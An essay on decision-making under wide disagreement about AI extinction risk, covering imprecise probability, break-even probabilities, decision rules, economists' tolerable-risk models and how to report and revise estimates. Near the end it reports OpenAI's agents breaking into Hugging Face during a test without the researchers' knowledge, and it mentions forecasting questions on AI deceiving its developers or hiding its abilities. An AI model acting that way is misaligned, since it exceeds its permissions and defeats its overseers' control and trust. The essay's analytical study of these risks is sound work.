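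Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses it as a problem for people who want the set to contain every probability compatible with the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma. If people keep every such probability, they may be unable to learn from new evidence, but if they remove some so that they can learn, they seem to be relying on something other than evidence.

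When events repeat, evidence can narrow the range if we limit how much weight each starting opinion in the set gets. Suppose each opinion about a coin counts as much as two imaginary past tosses. The starting probability of heads is then 1 if both imaginary tosses were heads and 0 if both were tails, and the other opinions fill the range between them. After 100 real tosses that all land heads, the probability of another head is 100/102 for the most sceptical opinion and 102/102 for the most confident, so the range has shrunk to between 98% and 100%. Extinction cannot be observed repeatedly, so a group has to narrow its starting range by argument.

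Panels that judge reasons before forming a range have already accepted the second half of the dilemma, because their ranges go beyond what the evidence strictly supports. They exclude 0 and 1 because nobody can defend certainty, and they exclude other figures because the arguments for them fail. Choosing any single starting probability also goes beyond the evidence. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that some forms of imprecise probability do better than ordinary probabilities on both learning and coherence, and he treats inertia as only an alleged problem.

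### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would have a single, sharp probability for any claim. He accepts that two rational people with the same evidence might have different probabilities, so his argument allows a panel's members to disagree. The argument is a problem for any person, or any group acting as a single person, that tries to make decisions using the whole range.

He imagines someone who cares only about money and knows in advance that she will be offered two bets in quick succession, with no new evidence in between. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow.

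| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5, so it is irrational to refuse both. For someone whose probability of rain is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, so she should take A if p is below 60% and B if p is above 40%. Every p meets at least one of these conditions, so nobody with a sharp probability should refuse both.

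Now suppose her probability is the range from 10% to 80%. Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Neither is clearly good, so it seems she may refuse A and then B, giving up the certain $5 from taking both. A panel that took a bet only when all its members approved would do the same.

Elga considers several ways to forbid it, and rejects them all:

1. She could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then she has to value every bet exactly, and her range no longer does anything.
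2. She could narrow her range after refusing bet A, keeping only the probabilities that justify the refusal, from 60% to 80%. But then her own choice would make her more confident of rain, as if putting on a raincoat were evidence about the weather.
3. She could plan to take B if she refuses A, or count refusing both as an irrational sequence even though each refusal is allowed. But when B arrives, its payoffs are the same whether or not anyone offered her A earlier, and she cares about nothing else.

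The midpoint rule is also hard to apply to AI risk because the midpoint depends heavily on the scale. The midpoint of 0.1% and 50% is about 25% in percentages but about 3% in log odds, so the panel would again have to choose which average to use.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended imprecise probabilities, accepted that refusing both bets can be rational, because a person need not use the same probability for each choice. Elga finds this implausible but says he has no further argument against it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga's argument falls short.

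Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that one rule escapes his argument. People who follow it think ahead and choose whatever has the best worst-case expected value across their range. Such a person sees that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end up with nothing. If she takes A, she will then want B as well, because the two together guarantee $5. So she takes both.

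The rule can make people pay to avoid information. Suppose the same person can win $15 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $10 if it lands tails. The bet is worth exactly $2.50 to her. Before she decides, a friend who has seen both the coin and tomorrow's weather offers to tell her whether "heads" and "rain" are both true or both false. If they match, her probability of heads becomes her probability of rain, anywhere from 10% to 80%. If they don't, it becomes anywhere from 20% to 90%. Either way the worst case is now an expected loss, so she would refuse the bet after hearing the answer, and she would pay up to $2.50 not to hear it.

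Philosophers use the term "dilation" for this widening of a range after new evidence. Nicholas Smith gives dilation and belief inertia as two of his reasons to replace imprecise probabilities with Dempster–Shafer belief functions, which let a person leave some belief uncommitted. Someone might put 5% on extinction and 40% on survival, and assign the other 55% to neither.

The dispute continues, and in July 2026 Grilo reposted Elga's paper and strongly agreed with it. But Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational people, and it doesn't tell a panel which sharp probability to adopt. One member who accepts it can act consistently on 3% and another on 30%, so the panel still has a range. The two bets do give the panel a practical reason to consider related decisions together, because if it judges each one separately against the whole range, it can reject a combination that every member would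 prefer.

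## Making decisions with a wide range

A panel that can't narrow its range may still be able to decide on a policy. Suppose its defensible range for the probability of extinction by AI before 2101 runs from 0.05% to 80%. The panel can agree on any policy that is worth adopting at every probability in that range, and reject any that isn't worth adopting even at 80%.

### Break-even probabilities

A policy's break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe above which the policy is worth its cost:

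break-even probability = cost / (loss × share of risk removed)

Suppose the catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 units, and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk, however large the risk is. The policy's average benefit is then 100 units times the probability of catastrophe. The table shows three versions of the policy that differ only in cost.

| Cost | Break-even probability | Average net gain if the risk is 0.05% | Average net gain if the risk is 80% |
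|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | +0.04 | +79.99 |
| 1 | 1% | −0.95 | +79 |
| 90 | 90% | −89.95 | −10 |

Anyone whose estimate falls in the range should accept the policy that costs 0.01 and reject the one that costs 90, so the panel can settle both without discussing P(doom) further. The width of the range matters only for the policy that costs 1, because its break-even probability falls inside the range.

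These costs are larger than they look. If 1,000 units represent the deaths of eight billion people, a cost of one unit is as bad as eight million deaths. Most rules that governments debate cost far less than that, but they would presumably also remove much less than a tenth of the risk.

The share of risk a policy removes therefore needs as much scrutiny as P(doom). If the policy that costs 1 removes only a hundredth of the risk, its break-even probability rises to 10%. If it removes a thousandth, the break-even probability is 100%, and even Yudkowsky should reject it. Two members who both put the risk at 5% can disagree about a policy only because they differ on how much of that risk it would remove.

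### Setting thresholds before estimating

Aryeh Englander, who was doing a PhD on how to estimate such risks, proposes that groups first find their thresholds, the values of P(doom) at which their decision would change, and only then collect estimates. If a group would do the same thing at any probability between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate is in that range, it can stop. Otherwise it should ask whether more analysis is worth the time and money. If so, it splits the question into parts, looks for better evidence on the parts that could change the decision, and continues until no further work could change it. Englander admits that he hasn't fully worked out the method, and that choosing the thresholds is the hard part.

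A wide range is a good reason to pay for further analysis only when the policy is expensive. Suppose the panel gives equal chances to the two ends of its range, and a perfect study would reveal which end is right. The panel would adopt the policy that costs 1 unit even without the study, so the study would help only by preventing a wasted purchase. That would save 0.95 units half the time, which makes the study worth about 0.48 units. For a version of the policy that costs 40 units, the same study would save 39.95 units half the time and be worth about 20.

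If an agency publishes the thresholds first, panel members who know that a policy needs 1% can adjust their estimates to fall above or below it. The agency could avoid this by having its officials set the thresholds and hiding them from the panel while it estimates the risk. Earthquake specialists similarly hide the predicted shaking from the people who choose the models.

### Rules for a divided group

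For the policy that costs 1, the panel needs some rule for choosing when its members' figures point in different directions.

The most familiar rule is to maximise expected value, which requires a single probability. The panel could get one by averaging its estimates. Averaging has its difficulties, but the choice of average hardly matters here. Suppose the panel gives some weight to 80% and the rest to 0.05%. The average passes 1% once the weight on 80% exceeds about 1.2%, so a panel that gives the pessimists a one-in-fifty chance of being right should adopt the policy.

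A worst-case rule doesn't need weights, but its two versions give different answers. The first uses the worst probability in the range. At 80%, the expected loss is 800 units without the policy and 721 with it, including the policy's cost, so the panel adopts the policy. The second uses the worst outcome. The catastrophe can happen with or without the policy, and the loss is then 1,001 units with it and 1,000 without, so the panel rejects the policy. The second version is useless here because it would reject every precaution that costs something and might fail.

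Under minimax regret, a group chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what the group got and what it could have got by choosing the best option for the true probability. The panel's largest regret from adopting is 0.95 units, which occurs if the risk is 0.05%. Its largest regret from refusing is 79 units, which occurs if the risk is 80%, so the panel adopts.

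When the only options are to accept or reject a policy like this one, a panel that uses minimax regret acts as if its probability were the midpoint of the range on the plain percentage scale. The panel's regrets are equal when the policy costs 40.025 units, which is also the cost at which the break-even probability equals that midpoint, 40.025%.

The table shows the highest cost at which each rule would still adopt a policy that removes a tenth of the risk.

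| Rule | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|
| Adopt only if everyone in the range agrees | 0.05 |
| Expected value, with the risk at 5% | 5 |
| Minimax regret | 40 |
| Worst probability in the range | 80 |

The panel could agree completely about its range and still disagree by a factor of 1,600 about what to spend.

Minimax regret has another weakness when there are more than two options, because adding an option the panel rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the policy that removes a tenth of the risk costs 45 units. Adopting it when the risk is very low wastes about 45 units, and refusing it when the risk is 80% gives up 35, so the panel refuses. Now a member proposes a drastic ban that costs 300 and removes half the risk. At 80% the ban would gain 100 units, so the largest regret from refusing both options is 100. The first policy's largest regret is 65, and the ban's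 is about 300. The panel therefore adopts the first policy, although it still rejects the ban. Anyone who understands the rule can exploit it this way, so the panel should fix its list of options before calculating regrets.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for problems, such as long-range water planning, where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts start by testing each proposed policy under many different assumptions, rather than by looking for the best policy. They find the conditions in which a policy does badly, then try to change it so that it works in those conditions. The decision-makers say what result would be good enough.

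Suppose the panel's members agree that they can accept a policy that loses at most 0.1 units if the risk is 0.05% and gains at least 60 if it is 80%. Adopting the policy that costs 1 fails the first test, and refusing it fails the second. So someone suggests a plan in stages. The panel spends 0.02 units now on monitoring, and buys the full policy only if the monitoring gives a warning. If the risk is 80%, a warning comes in time with a probability of 90%. If the risk is 0.05%, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. The average results are

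at 80%: 0.90 × 79 − 0.02 ≈ +71

at 0.05%: 0.05 × (−0.95) − 0.02 ≈ −0.07

The staged plan passes both tests. Immediate adoption is still the better choice under minimax regret, since waiting risks a regret of about 8 units and adopting at once risks only 0.95. The choice between them depends on whether a small certain waste bothers the people who have to approve it. Legislators who doubt the risk may well refuse to pay 1 unit now but agree to pay 0.02.

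The plan depends on the assumption that a warning would come in time in 90% of cases. If the figure were below about 76%, the gain at the top of the range would fall below 60 and the plan would fail. The panel is now arguing about warnings rather than P(doom), as Carlsmith and Soares mostly were. This change is some progress, because smaller incidents can show whether people notice warnings and act on them. But someone who thinks a dangerous AI would hide its abilities until it was too late will reject the 90%, and should want the full policy now.

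### How the upper end decides

In the example, a group using minimax regret adopts the policy that costs 1 whenever the top of its range is above 1.95%. The bottom of the range has almost no effect on the decision. If the lowest estimate fell from 0.05% to one in a billion, the threshold for the top would rise only to 2%. Expected value also depends mainly on the high figures, unless the group gives them almost no weight.

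This follows from the assumption that a missed catastrophe does far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. But it means that a member who opposes the policy has to get the high estimates excluded from the range, because lowering the bottom of the range won't defeat the policy. A member who supports the policy has to keep those estimates in. The dispute about which estimates are defensible then becomes a dispute about the policy, and each side has a reason to distort the tests.

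A group can reduce this danger by fixing its range before anyone names a policy. It should also report which estimate the decision depends on. Critics can then challenge a specific claim, such as "We adopted this because we could not exclude a risk above 2%", which they could not do if an agency cited only the full range of 0.05% to 80%.

The upper end of the range also stops favouring action if the policy might backfire. Suppose nobody knows whether a restriction on AI would lower the risk by a tenth or raise it by a tenth, perhaps by driving development into secret military projects. At a P(doom) of 80%, adopting the restriction could lose 81 units, including its cost, and refusing it could give up 79, so minimax regret narrowly favours refusing. A higher P(doom) makes it more important to learn whether the policy raises or lowers the risk, but doesn't make the policy any better.

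### Losses without a limit

The break-even formula works only if the loss is finite. As the loss grows, every break-even probability shrinks towards zero. If the catastrophe causes a loss of a trillion units instead of 1,000, even the policy that costs 90 is worth adopting at any probability above about one in a billion, which includes the panel's whole range.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any policy that might slightly reduce the risk has a break-even probability of zero, whatever it costs. The opposite policy does too, if it might prevent extinction from another cause. Pascal's mugging relies on this weakness, and switching to minimax regret doesn't fix it, because the regrets also become infinite.

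The group therefore has to cap the loss before it starts, either by counting only people alive now or by adding a fixed allowance for future generations. Either choice is a moral judgement that the group should state openly, since a member who wants a different answer can get it by changing the cap. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* observes that policymakers give little credence to infinities. That seems sensible, but they still have to decide which finite figure to use.

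### Policies that hold at both ends

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid most of these calculations by choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence.

In the terms of the example, a policy meets their condition if its ordinary benefits cover its cost. Suppose a security rule for AI companies costs 1 unit, prevents 1.2 units of theft and fraud, and removes 0.5% of the risk of catastrophe. The rule's net benefit is 0.2 units if that risk is zero and 4.2 units if it is 80%. Panel members have no reason to object wherever their estimates fall in the range, and they need not agree that extinction is possible.

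A policy can pass that test and still fail the one that a reader of their essay added, which is whether the policy does good if the risk is high. Suppose a subsidy for openly released AI models brings 5 units of ordinary benefits and raises the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of its present size. If the risk is negligible, the subsidy gains 5 units. If the risk is 80%, the subsidy also adds 8 units of expected losses, so it does more harm than good. It is worth having only if the risk is below its break-even probability of 50%. A group that checked policies only against a negligible risk would approve it.

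A policy that passes both tests may still not be enough. At 80%, the security rule gains 4.2 units, while the policy that costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk gains 79. A government that adopted only measures nobody could object to would give up nearly all of that gain. It can adopt both, and the uncontroversial rule is a sensible first step, but adopting it doesn't settle whether to adopt the other policy.

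Liability law lets people act on their own estimates of the risk. Another reader suggested watching how strongly a company objects to laws that would make it pay for disasters caused by its AI, since a company that really believes the risk is close to zero should expect to pay almost nothing. This test works for disasters that leave victims who can sue and courts that can hear them. A further reader pointed out that it fails for extinction, which markets can't price the way they price a company's collapse.

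### How much risk economists would accept

Some economists have tried to calculate a threshold for a much bigger decision, whether to build very powerful AI at all. They ask what chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the wealth AI might bring.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure. He asks how many years people should run this AI before switching it off.

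His answer depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. At 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, so there is a limit to how much welfare money can add.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. He assumes that each year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of losing everything. Another year of AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which happens as people get richer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, people stop using AI once they are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years of growth and carries a total risk of about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, they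 stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. With a coefficient of 3, they accept a total risk of only 2%.

If the AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, the bargain is good only while a year of life is worth less than five times a year's consumption. A year of life is already worth six times that, so people should switch the AI off immediately at any of these coefficients. Doubling the invented annual chance from 1% to 2% therefore lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to zero.

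The cautious versions allow so little risk because welfare in them has a ceiling. With a coefficient of 2, Jones's figures put Americans today at six sevenths of the highest possible welfare. Even infinite wealth would add only the last seventh, so it could justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

*'The AI Dilemma'*, a follow-up for people in effective altruism, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for economic growth without advanced AI. This growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because at 2% a year people would become 55 times richer in about 200 years anyway, and AI would just make that happen sooner.

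Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and compares two futures. In one, AI never takes over and the economy grows at 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and either kills everyone at once or serves people well and raises growth to 30%. The planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year. With a risk aversion coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the highest P(doom) the planner would tolerate is 0.28%. (One passage prints 0.0028%, but their table and summary give 0.28%.) The limit is about 45% with a coefficient of 1 and about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2.

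The AI growth rate matters much less. At a coefficient of 1.5, cutting it from 30% to 5% lowers the tolerable risk only from 0.28% to 0.11%.

The result depends about as much on how far above subsistence people live today as on risk aversion, because Growiec and Prettner give life zero value at bare subsistence. Their published figures fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. That looks like a year's consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar a year, which nobody could live on. It also implies that, at a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones. The last column below shows the tolerable risk recalculated in the same model with Jones's value.

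| Coefficient of risk aversion | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest tolerable risk, as published | Highest tolerable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

So the 0.28% result comes mostly from the choice of subsistence level. Jones's value may also be wrong for extinction, since it comes from what Americans pay to avoid small risks to themselves. People may reasonably care more about extinction than about eight billion separate deaths.

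Unlimited welfare causes the same problem as unlimited losses. At a coefficient of 0.7, welfare has no ceiling and rises so fast with income that the future with AI is often infinitely good. The planner then accepts any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty. With a discount rate of 0.2%, the future without AI is infinitely good as well, and Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison as "not defined".

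### Paying to reduce the risk

A planner can accept a large risk and still want to spend a lot to reduce it. With a coefficient of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would tolerate a 45% chance of extinction if there were no safer way to get the benefits. The same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance.

They also claim, not quite correctly, that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even at LeCun's very low estimate. The calculation uses a total risk of about 2% once AI has taken over, whereas in their own illustration LeCun's 0.01% is that low partly because a takeover is very unlikely. For an immediate risk of 0.01%, the same formula gives about 0.2% of consumption a year. Worldwide that is still roughly $100 billion, and they cite an estimate that people spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020.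 Their conclusion that the world spends too little still holds, provided that the spending would actually reduce the risk.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion without placing any value on future generations. By his figures, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. In most versions of his model, the right amount is at least 1% of GDP a year. Stanford GSB (2026), where Jones teaches, puts 1% at more than $310 billion a year for the United States and reports that the right amount is over 20% of GDP in some scenarios.

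These results are easier to judge as break-even probabilities. Spending 1% of GDP for 20 years would cost each American about $18,000, ignoring growth and interest. If a life is worth $10 million and the programme removes a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability is

18,000 / (10,000,000 × 0.1) = 1.8%

The figure is about 0.4% if the spending removes half the risk, and 18% if it removes a hundredth. All three figures lie inside the panel's range of 0.05% to 80%. Jones says the excerpted case for 5% depends on how effective the spending is, and nobody has shown that AI safety research could absorb $310 billion a year and still remove a tenth of the risk.

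### Longer lives

Jones found that one benefit, longer life through curing diseases, can make even cautious people accept a large risk from AI. They would gain the same thing they stand to lose, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, but would live another 80 instead if AI went well, breaks even at a 50% chance of dying immediately.

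Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this much further. He counts only people now alive and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. If success extended life expectancy from 40 more years to 1,400, the break-even probability would be

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

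His fuller models account for safety progress, discounting and the quality of those extra years, and still often favour accepting a high probability of catastrophe. The mathematician Haggstrom objects to considering only people alive today, and notes that in some cases the paper recommends launching immediately at a risk of 95%.

Another critic points out that the simple calculation gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die. Few people would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Anyone who refuses must think that something besides the average number of years matters, such as consent or the survival of humanity, and the 97% figure doesn't account for these.

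For a panel with a range of 0.05% to 80%, these thresholds can matter more than the estimates. Every estimate in the range is above Growiec and Prettner's threshold of 0.001%, so under that threshold everyone should refuse to build the AI, while under Bostrom's 97% everyone should agree to build it. The panel should therefore settle whose lives it counts, and how much it values longer or richer lives, before it spends more time on P(doom).

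## Reporting the range and revising it

If a panel announces only that the risk of extinction is between 0.05% and 80%, many readers will think somebody has measured it. Gold (2026) makes this complaint about Hubinger's figure in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. When a head of alignment science says "10%", most people without technical training, including journalists, take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

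### Probability and confidence

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish the probability of an event from how confident we should be in our estimate of it. That confidence depends on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate.

A garage with thousands of repair records might give a car a 10% chance of breaking down this year. A panel might give extinction a 10% chance because that is the median of its members' estimates. The probabilities are the same, but the garage has much better evidence, and other garages would probably agree with it.

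When to act on an estimate depends partly on whether new information could change it. If a doctor gives a lump a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a biopsy next week will show whether it is, the patient should usually wait for the result before having surgery, but waiting achieves nothing if no test exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this framework in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think P(doom) estimates do badly on evidence and agreement, but they don't say how the estimates do on new information.

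The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. It rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far it agrees. For likelihood it uses fixed terms, some of which overlap. The table shows how those terms would describe some estimates of AI risk.

| IPCC term | Probability | Estimate it would describe |
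|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% | Yampolskiy's 99.99% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% | Yudkowsky's lower limit of 95% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% | Soares's 77% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% | Irving's coin toss |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% | Khan's 15% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% | AI researchers' median of 5% in 2023 |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% | Superforecasters' 0.38%, LeCun's 0.01% |

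A panel on AI risk should give numbers, because fixed verbal terms are poorly suited to extinction. Such terms ensure that different authors mean the same thing by "unlikely", but "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1% and one in a million. A minister who read that extinction was "very unlikely" might also not guess that this could mean 5%.

The IPCC uses likelihood terms only when the evidence supports a quantified judgement. A panel that applied this rule strictly to extinction by AI would probably publish no probability. If the panel needs figures to choose a policy, it can publish them, but it should say in the same sentence that its confidence is low.

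The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, uses words rather than numbers to describe the disagreement about loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm would be. Readers won't mistake these descriptions for measurements, but they also can't tell whether "implausible" means 1% or one in a million, so they can't compare that view with a policy's break-even probability.

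### Labels and bounds that mislead

A panel can avoid confusion by leaving out words like "optimistic" and giving each figure in two forms, such as "15%, or about 1 in 7". Lina Khan bewildered experts when she called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. That is only slightly below the risk of one turn at Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, which is about 17%. But 15% also counts as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so perhaps her choice of word was less strange than it seemed.

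Lower bounds cause a different problem. Hubinger wrote "more than 10%", which allows anything up to certainty, but headlines soon reported this as 10%. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. (Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) A critic later granted that such a bound may be enough for the argument, but objected that readers never learn the writer's actual estimate and remember the lowest figure the writer considered reasonable.

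A range with two ends can also mislead. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from AI within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. The same critic believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have put the probability of a similar claim above 10%. If so, 80,000 Hours gave a range that excluded most specialists' estimates and didn't tell readers. The critic added that the difficulty of forecasting AI was a reason to widen the range, not to set it below the specialists' estimates.

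Another reader doubted the 80% and proposed a bet on it. A third pointed out that specialists are self-selected, so an outsider can reasonably give a lower estimate. That may be right, but 80,000 Hours should then have said that it disagreed with the specialists and why. Carlsmith, who took part in the discussion, warned that inflating estimates out of caution is also misleading. A panel should therefore list the well-known estimates above and below its range and explain why it excluded them.

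### Naming in advance what would move the range

Before publishing a range, a panel should ask each member which events would change their estimate, in which direction and by how much. Otherwise members can interpret whatever happens as support for what they already believed.

The Forecasting Research Institute already asks the AI models behind its AIRO dashboard how their risk estimates would change if AI capabilities exceeded their median forecast. The models forecast the highest score that any AI will have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. On 10 September 2026, their median forecast for the following March was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.42, which would raise the published estimate from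 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the March score is that high, anyone can check whether the models' estimates rise as much as they predicted.

Finding events that would tell a panel something about extinction is harder. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method for doing so at the same institute:

1. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, then named events that would change the estimate considerably. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, though that could assume an earlier event had happened.
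2. A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions and deadlines.
3. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers drew up a shortlist.
4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 worried experts answered a random selection. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

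A conditional tree is a diagram of the results. It starts from someone's present estimate, branches on whether each event happens, and shows the revised estimate at the end of each branch.

The researchers ranked the questions by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove on average. Let U be extinction, C the event in the question, and H(p) the uncertainty, in bits, of someone who gives a probability of p:

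H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The share of uncertainty removed is

1 − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))] / H(P(U))

One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%. They also gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030. They would raise their extinction estimate to 10% if this happened, and would have to lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. Their uncertainty about extinction is 0.0114 bits now and would average 0.0085 bits once they knew whether the event had happened, a reduction of about 25%.

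A question therefore scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. The table gives the averages for some questions.

| Event | Sceptics: change in estimate if it happens | Sceptics: uncertainty removed | Worried experts: change in estimate if it happens | Worried experts: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or work by 2030 | × 13.4 | 3.55% | × 1.9 | 1.26% |
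| An AI from a leading company deceives its developers by 2030 | × 3.2 | 0.98% | × 1.1 | 0.85% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response fails | × 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked | not asked |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power by 2050 | × 2.4 | 1.59% | × 1.4 | 3.00% |
| AI matches people on set exams by 2040 | × 1.0 | 0.14% | × 1.4 | 4.19% |
| No AI is both generally capable and apparently safe by 2070 | × 0.8 | 0.37% | × 1.5 | 14.71% |

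Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, the one about shutting people out scored highest in both groups. But most of the sceptics' score comes from the one person in the example. The answer would hardly change the other seven sceptics' estimates on average, and it would remove only about 0.5% of their uncertainty.

So even the best of these questions should remove less than 4% of the sceptics' uncertainty by 2030, and little more than 1% of the worried experts'. Neither group expects any one of these answers to change its estimates much, so a panel would gain little by delaying a decision until 2030. The worried experts expected to learn much more from the questions with later deadlines, but by then there may be less time to act on the answers.

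The event in the last row would make the sceptics less worried and the experts more worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest the sceptics would take it to mean that nobody had built generally capable AI. If a panel agreed only to review its range when a certain event happened, members could agree that it had happened and still revise in opposite directions.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of four events: AI killing more than a million people, AI shutting people out, power-seeking AI, and experts concluding that a pathogen able to threaten extinction would be cheap to make. Their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to about 10% if all four happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did. So even after all four events, these sceptics expect they would be only about as worried as the median AI researcher was in December 2024.

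For events due by 2030, the researchers' questions were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, based on the superforecasters' answers. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the popular questions covered topics like chess and films, and nobody had written them to help predict extinction.

The samples were also very small, and no two questions' scores differed significantly within either group. One question, about AI buying goods without human approval, was chosen at random from those that did badly in the first round, yet it came second among the experts' questions for 2030. A panel should therefore copy the method but not the ranking. The researchers recommend a version that needs fewer resources, with only one or two questions from each interview.

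### Changes of mind that people can foresee

Carlsmith noticed that many people, himself included, became more worried about AI each time an impressive new model came out, although they had known better models were coming. He accepted the arguments for worrying years before the danger felt real to him, and thinks people should try to take account now of what they expect to learn later.

Since a person's present estimate should equal the average of their expected future estimates, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Suppose a member's estimate is 1%, but she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rise to 2% in the next few years. Those cases alone contribute 1.2% to the average, so her estimate should already be above 1%. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study often made a similar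 mistake at first, and the survey asked them to correct it.

This doesn't mean that nobody can predict which way their estimate will move. Suppose a member thinks there is a 90% chance that AI agents will break out of another test next year. He would then put extinction at 11%, and otherwise at 1%. His present estimate should be

0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

He will probably become more worried, but only slightly. If no breakout happens, he has to lower his estimate to a tenth of what it was.

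An estimate with a deadline can also fall just because time passes. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year from 2027 through 2050, the chance of one by the end of 2050 is about 21% at the start of 2027. If none has happened by the start of 2037, the chance is about 13%. A panel should say how much of any fall is due to time passing, or readers may think AI has become safer.

Repeated swings are a warning sign. A coherent person at 20% can give at most a two-thirds chance to ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance to ever returning to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore at most

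(2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If a panel's estimate moves up and down like this at every review, the panel is probably reporting its members' moods.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in move the estimates?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. The research group METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published on insider.gr, says fears of AI catastrophe may have entered public consciousness in the two months that followed. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests the hack was one reason Hubinger's post provoked a strong reaction.

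It is harder to show that the break-in changed anyone's estimate. The AI models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard gave higher figures in September than its human experts had given in May and June, for example 0.47% against 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030. But the gap may exist only because the forecasters are different.

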